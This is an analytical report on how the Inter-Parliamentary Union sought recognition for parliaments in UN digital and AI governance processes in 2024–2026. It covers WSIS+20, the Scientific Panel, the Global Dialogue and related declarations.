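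The two organizations promised more training and help with access to AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *High-Level Dialogue* (2025). The session's organizer presented the WSIS+20 review as an opportunity for parliaments, but the dialogue does not seem to have produced any wording for the review. The dialogue belongs with the statements, though the promised training may be more useful to a legislator than a sentence in a resolution.

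At an online stakeholder consultation on 14 October, Andy Richardson of the IPU cited Action 55 of the Pact and asked for the Assembly's resolution to include "provisions for systematic parliamentary engagement in WSIS and IGF processes" (Richardson, 2025, *Contribution to the WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultations*). He said parliaments would be active partners, able to tell negotiators what was feasible and what citizens were demanding. He argued that people worried about digital policy write to their elected representatives and "don't write to technical committees". He added that the IPU supported the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society join the discussion alongside governments.

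The request was in time, since the first revised draft in the UN General Assembly is dated 7 November. But it was rather general. Richardson did not say what systematic engagement would involve, and he offered no wording that a friendly diplomat could have proposed as an amendment. It also did not help that the IPU made its case in a consultation for stakeholders of every kind, when the Secretary-General had recommended treating parliaments differently from civil society and business.

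The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome on 17 December 2025 as resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). None of its 127 paragraphs mentions parliaments. Governments welcomed the Pact for the Future in the preamble but did not cite Action 55 or resolution 79/319. The resolution comes closest to acknowledging legislators when it says that governments are building on the outcomes of the IGF in Norway and the July forum in Geneva, since legislators took part in both.

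The traditional WSIS list of parties to digital cooperation explains some of the gaps. The resolution uses it six times, naming governments, the private sector, civil society, international organizations, and the technical and academic communities. Parliaments have to fit in under "other relevant stakeholders" or, through the IPU, under international organizations. A diplomat might also say that "governments" in UN usage covers all the organs of a state. That reading is harder to maintain for the paragraph on training, which commends work to develop the skills of "civil servants and the judiciary" but omits the legislature.

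In the section on the IGF, governments welcomed the forum's growth from an annual meeting into a wider system. They mentioned its policy networks, advisory group, Leadership Panel and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, but not the Parliamentary Track, which had then been running for six years.

Governments spent more effort on a place for themselves. Some states wanted a governmental segment at the IGF, while others feared that it would weaken the forum's multi-stakeholder character. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* notes that the IGF already had tracks for particular groups, including parliamentarians. The compromise was a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", which Global Partners Digital (2025) noted left practical questions open. If legislators count as stakeholders, they could attend the same session as their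 own ministers, an opportunity the Parliamentary Track has not regularly provided.

It is not clear that any government took up the IPU's request, and the negotiations left little room for a request without a determined sponsor. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the applause was restrained, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*. The United States objected to every reference to gender, climate and the Sustainable Development Goals, while the developing countries of the G77 and China found the text too weak on money and on the role of governments. The IPU made its public request only nine weeks before the process ended, though it may also have lobbied privately. For the Pact, it had worked with missions for almost eight months before adoption.

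### What a mention is worth

Mentioning parliamentarians in a UN text can matter because UN officials work from mandates. In resolution 80/173, governments called on the UN's working group on AI to help fill gaps in training by setting up an AI fellowship for "government officials". If they had added "and parliamentarians", legislators would have had a claim to places on it. Without those words, their inclusion depends on how broadly "government officials" is interpreted.

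Governments also reuse wording from earlier texts. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* states that "the pace and power of emerging technologies" are creating new possibilities and new risks, and governments repeated the sentence in the WSIS+20 outcome fifteen months later. Delegations can easily repeat a phrase they have already accepted, whereas a new one needs a sponsor and may start an argument. The Compact left parliaments out, so the IPU could not draw on it for accepted wording about them. It could still quote Action 55, as Richardson did, but that came from the part of the Pact on global governance, and the WSIS+20 negotiators did not carry it over.

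Legislators can use language agreed at the UN to press their own ministers. For example, a legislator who wants a hearing on the country's position at the UN can point out that the government agreed to deeper parliamentary engagement. The IPU's members seem to have had something like this in mind when, in a text the IPU published soon after the summit, they spoke of legislators' obligation to hold governments to the full implementation of the Pact. This works best in parliaments where ministers already have to answer questions, although those parliaments need the agreed language least.

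Much of what legislators have gained in digital policy did not depend on any such phrase. The Parliamentary Track began five years before Action 55 because the IGF's organizers and host parliaments wanted it, and the ITU's promises of training rest on its understanding with the IPU, which is also based in Geneva. The most useful part of resolution 80/173 for legislators may be paragraph 99, which made the IGF a permanent UN forum. Governments had previously renewed its mandate for fixed terms, and the Parliamentary Track would have ended if they had stopped. Paragraph 99 also keeps the IGF Secretariat in its present UN department. Governments did not settle its long-term funding, but asked the Secretary-General to propose a solution by September 2026.

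## The IPU and the UN's AI bodies

The UN has also created bodies that work only on AI. The Secretary-General's Advisory Body finished its work in 2024, and the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue began theirs in 2026. The IPU can send evidence to an expert body, a legislator can sit on one, and either can speak at a meeting of governments. All three can be described as parliamentary involvement, but they differ greatly in influence. Experts may ignore the evidence they receive. A member of an expert body helps write its report but serves in a personal capacity. A speaker at a meeting of governments usually has a few minutes to address people who can act, and no control over what they do afterwards.

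### Legislators and the Advisory Body

In March 2024, before the IPU had an agreed policy on AI, it sent the Advisory Body written comments on the Body's interim report. The comments came from the two rapporteurs preparing the IPU's AI resolution for debate, Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, and Neema Lugangira, then a member of parliament in Tanzania. They recount the submission in their memorandum on the draft resolution, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024). The rapporteurs described parliaments as "enablers of AI governance" and repeated the IPU's argument about unfulfilled commitments. They asked the Body's experts to insist on involving parliaments at the national, regional and international levels.

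The experts do not seem to have taken up this request. Their final report of September 2024 made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, but none was about parliaments. The request also did not say what involvement at the international level would consist of, so even experts who supported it would have had to work out a proposal themselves.

Experts had more chances to brief legislators than the reverse. Between January and March 2024, the rapporteurs held three online workshops to prepare the resolution. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, spoke at the first, on recent advances in AI. Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government and a member of the Advisory Body, spoke at the second, on the effects of AI on society. An official from the office of the UN's technology envoy joined the third,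 on how governments were responding. Thigo may have learned something about parliaments' concerns, but he was there to inform the IPU, not to collect evidence for the Advisory Body.

In a speech in New York, *Discours de M. Martin Chungong, Secrétaire général de l'UIP*, Chungong (2025) said that two leading parliamentarians also sat on the Advisory Body itself, and cited this as an example of how parliaments could be linked to international work on AI. He did not name them, but they were probably Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and Anna Christmann of the German Bundestag. Both had other qualifications, since Al-Abdulkarim is a computer scientist and Christmann was then the German government's coordinator for aerospace policy.

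Members of the Advisory Body served as individuals, so no parliament could instruct these two legislators or require them to report back. A parliament also has no single opinion for a member to pass on until it has voted, and the Bundestag and the Shura Council would be unlikely to vote the same way on, say, surveillance. Thigo likewise worked for Kenya's government but was not its delegate. A legislator on an expert body can still explain how a bill passes through committee or why a law that looks sensible on paper would fail, and can argue for specific wording while colleagues are writing the report. The IPU could not do as much with a letter, but this contribution depends on who the legislator is.

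### The resolution of October 2024

On 17 October 2024, the last day of the IPU Assembly, the rapporteurs presented the resolution to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 parliaments, according to the Canadian Group's *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union’s resolution* (2024).

Most of the 25 numbered paragraphs in the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) concern what parliaments should do in their own countries. Members called for legal frameworks that require transparency, make public and private users of AI accountable, and give victims a remedy. They wanted parliaments to check existing laws for loopholes, act against deepfake intimate images, curb unwarranted surveillance, and train their own members and staff. On international matters, they insisted that all countries take part equally in debates on AI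 standards. They also opposed the "decoupling" of data sets and AI models, meaning their separation into closed national or regional systems.

Only paragraph 24 deals directly with a parliamentary role in bodies such as the UN. In it, members invited the IPU to "explore modalities of providing a parliamentary input" to multilateral work on AI. This authorizes the IPU to look for a way to contribute, but falls well short of demanding a seat. Members also asked parliaments to contribute to global standards, but wrote in the preamble that any initiative to regulate AI should recognize national sovereignty. Including both statements probably made unanimity easier, but it left the IPU with no agreed answer when governments argue about how far international rules should limit what states may do, which is one of the main questions on which it might have something to say.

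### What resolution 79/325 created

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025 to carry out a commitment in the Global Digital Compact. According to *UN AI Governance*, by the civil society group Global Partners Digital, the Scientific Panel presents an assessment at each session of the Dialogue, where participants discuss it but make no binding decisions. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, both ambassadors to the UN, write a summary that governments do not negotiate. Global Partners Digital thinks this reduces the summary's political weight.

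The resolution seems to give parliaments no place of their own. The participants in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance are governments, the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community. The IPU can attend as an international organization, and a legislator can attend in a national delegation or with one of the other groups.

There is no negotiated text, so the IPU cannot ask friendly missions to propose a phrase, as it did for the Pact for the Future. It also does not need to, because the two co-chairs can decide to mention parliaments in the summary without any other government's agreement. However, a mention obtained this way would carry less weight in the next negotiation.

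The Panel is harder to approach. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes them as coming from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community. None seems to be a serving legislator. The General Assembly gave the Panel a scientific mandate, under which its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel therefore could not tell governments to involve parliaments, as the IPU had asked the Advisory Body to do. It could only report evidence on whether parliamentary oversight of AI works.

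The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented its preliminary report in July. The executive summary is written for member states and policymakers and does not mention parliaments, but some of the report's findings would be useful to legislators. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most advanced models. Dozens of governance instruments are in use, but few measure real-world effects. Policymakers also face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time good evidence of a harm exists, it may be too late to act on it. The IPU's tracker lists laws and hearings but does not show whether any of them worked. To interest the Panel, the IPU would need to follow a few of those laws and find out what changed.

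On 25 September 2025, at an informal meeting in New York to launch the Dialogue, Chungong asked on the IPU's behalf for parliaments to be included and offered the IPU's services as a facilitator. He conceded that parliamentarians are not technical experts. But they weigh competing interests every day and have to listen to citizens' hopes and fears, and he said the Dialogue would need that political perspective to succeed. More than 50 parliaments were already acting on AI, and he wanted their work tied closely to international processes.

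The argument about expertise is a good one. Scientists can estimate how often a system for allocating benefits makes mistakes, but they have no special authority to decide how many mistakes are acceptable or who should bear them. Ministers can also claim that authority, though, and they were already invited. The appeal came a month after the General Assembly adopted the rules, and Chungong made no specific request, such as a session for legislators or a speaking slot in the plenary. It is unclear whether the IPU made a submission while governments were negotiating the resolution, or later used the portal for written contributions that the UN opened before the first Dialogue.

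### Kuala Lumpur and the reporting dates

Two months after Chungong's speech, the conference on responsible AI in Malaysia ended with the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), in which the participants asked governments, companies and others to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines" that AI must never cross. They rejected the concentration of power "in the hands of a few actors" and wanted an equal voice for the Global South.

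They also made 13 recommendations to parliaments, most of them practical and domestic. For example, a parliament should assess its own readiness for AI, give a committee the power to scrutinize the technology, agree rules with the political parties on AI in election campaigns, and check the government's progress on its national AI strategy. In Recommendation 10, the only one about international talks, they ask parliaments to engage with the talks but don't say how. In Recommendation 13, they propose a shared AI platform to help parliaments with research, drafting and casework, which might help a small legislature more than a speaking slot in Geneva would.

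The organizers have since slightly overstated the declaration's support. ITU's *Parliamentary Dialogue on Digital Governance* (2026), the programme entry for a session in Geneva, says that more than 200 parliamentarians from 65 countries endorsed it. The declaration's own count is of "parliamentarians and staff", some of them from devolved legislatures. They attended a conference and did not vote as delegations, so the text has less authority than the Assembly's resolution.

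The declaration was more specific about follow-up than any of the Parliamentary Track's documents. It set 1 June 2026 as the date for all parliaments to send a progress update, and 1 August 2026 for the organizers to publish a status report. The IPU followed up on 20 May with an online seminar on parliamentary oversight of AI, which Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI* called the first substantive exchange among parliaments since Kuala Lumpur. According to the IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026), parliaments were beginning to examine how governments use and buy AI.

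It is not clear whether parliaments sent their updates or whether the organizers published the report. The IPU's web page on artificial intelligence shows an issue brief, a guide to children's rights and a set of case studies as the latest publications, but no status report. The closest substitute may be *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note issued on 7 October 2026 by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), one of the conference organizers. It covers parliaments' priorities, their first steps and the support they need. UNDP does not present it as the report due in August, and a general overview would not show which parliaments had acted on which recommendation. The joint progress report that legislators requested in Riyadh in 2024 also seems never to have appeared, which gives some reason to doubt that this one was published.

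On 18 April 2026, during the Assembly in Istanbul, the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted a motion on AI. The committee called on parliaments to carry out the 13 recommendations but did not mention the June deadline, which was six weeks away. All four of its requests were to member parliaments rather than the UN. IPU (2026), the record of the Istanbul proceedings, lists the motion among the committee documents, separately from the resolutions that the full Assembly adopted. The October 2024 resolution therefore remained the stronger basis for speaking on behalf of the IPU's members.

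### The week in Geneva, July 2026

From 6 to 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum. The IPU organized an event at each with UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, which has 180 member parliaments and legislatures.

The Dialogue on 6 and 7 July had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On the first morning, governments had a two-hour plenary and other stakeholders had one hour, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Discussions on four themes followed. The legislators' meeting was a side event on one of these themes, human rights, transparency and human oversight. Side events run alongside the official programme, and delegates who are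 busy elsewhere can miss them.

The discussion there was about national practice. Jordan governs AI through legal instruments and measures progress against its national strategy. Romania has proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, while in Britain existing committees and all-party groups handle the subject. The IPU summarized the message as that democratic institutions have to govern AI, a job that "cannot be left to those with technical expertise". But the legislators also asked for technical help, and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) adds that AI develops much faster than legislative cycles. The message and the request are compatible, because a committee needs advisers to disagree with experts, and a legislature without advisers will in practice defer to the ministry or the company.

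On 7 July the IPU held a half-hour panel at AI for Good on how parliaments shape, fund and oversee national AI strategies. One example was Jordan's use of AI to deal with water shortages.

The session at the WSIS Forum on 10 July had the most specific aim. The original summit divided its programme into eleven "Action Lines", such as capacity-building and ethics, and the UN agencies in charge of them have to produce roadmaps in 2027. The organizers wanted to discuss how those roadmaps could formally recognize the work of parliaments. In ITU's programme entry, they argued that the General Assembly's WSIS+20 resolution had reaffirmed the role of national laws, and that making laws depends on parliaments. This is a generous reading, since the resolution never mentions parliaments, but it may be enough because the agencies write the roadmaps, and ITU is both one of those agencies and the session's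 host. Recognition in the roadmaps looks easier to obtain than anything else the IPU sought in Geneva.

The panel was less parliamentary than its title suggested. The programme listed five speakers and a moderator, Anda Filip of the IPU. The Speaker of Azerbaijan's parliament and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, were due to join online. Lord Nagaraju of the British House of Lords, an appointed chamber, was the only serving legislator due to speak in person. The other two speakers, one of them Lugangira, were former members of parliament. This line-up matters little for an exchange of experience, but it matters more if the session is meant to show that elected representatives have a voice in the UN's digital work.

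In a briefing note of 18 June, the IPU advised parliamentarians to seek places in their national delegations, which would give them access to the governments' plenary. The note came 18 days before the Dialogue opened, when many governments had probably already chosen their delegates. The IPU's account of the week does not mention anyone who got in this way. Some may have, since a legislator in a delegation speaks for the government and could easily go unnoticed.

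The co-chairs' summary came out later. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Parliaments are not among them, but the IPU could quote what the co-chairs wrote on two of the areas. They wrote that gaps in "technical and institutional capacity" affect which countries can govern AI, and a legislature with no AI adviser has such a gap. They also wrote that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. ITU reported that Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, told the Dialogue that a lack of oversight capacity was one of the least discussed AI divides. The legislators had made much the same point, but none of this shows that the side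 event affected the main discussion.

### Extreme risks and the next meetings

Later in 2026 the IPU published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on what legislators can do about extreme risks from AI, including through international cooperation. In the notice for its online seminar on the same subject, the IPU lists four concerns: cyberattacks, including on the systems that control nuclear weapons; help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. It cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched at the UN in September 2025 for outright prohibitions and a binding international agreement. The IPU argues that elected representatives have to help set the limit of acceptable risk because that limit is "a judgement about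 what a society is willing to accept".

Experts still have to establish what a system can do before anyone can decide whether to ban it, and few parliaments could check what a company says about its own system. Even so, the claim is more convincing for red lines than for most AI policy, because banning a whole class of systems means losing their benefits as well as avoiding their dangers, and voters may reasonably want a say in that.

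A binding agreement would also improve the position of parliaments more than anything the IPU has asked for at the Dialogue. Many countries' constitutions require parliament to approve such a treaty, so legislators would get a ratification vote, which they did not have on the Global Digital Compact. However, the Dialogue cannot produce a treaty, and the co-chairs' four areas of agreement do not include red lines, although participants raised them in the human rights discussion. In *Democracy Cannot Be Automated*, a speech at the AI summit in New Delhi, Chungong (2026) complained that international AI governance was "fragmented and short on binding commitments", and gave parliaments the task of holding governments to their summit promises. The IPU itself also has a weak mandate to seek binding rules. In its October 2024 resolution, it regretted the lack of a global framework but did not mention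 red lines or a treaty, and the call for red lines in Kuala Lumpur came from a conference.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's yearly forum on science and technology for development, and will draw on the Panel's next annual report. According to the United Nations, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026. In early December, legislators who wanted to join their national delegations had about five months before the meeting, much longer than they had after the IPU's advice before Geneva. Global Partners Digital expects the Compact to be reviewed at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027 and runs into 2028. Governments will negotiate there again, and the IPU will need a sponsor for any wording on parliaments.
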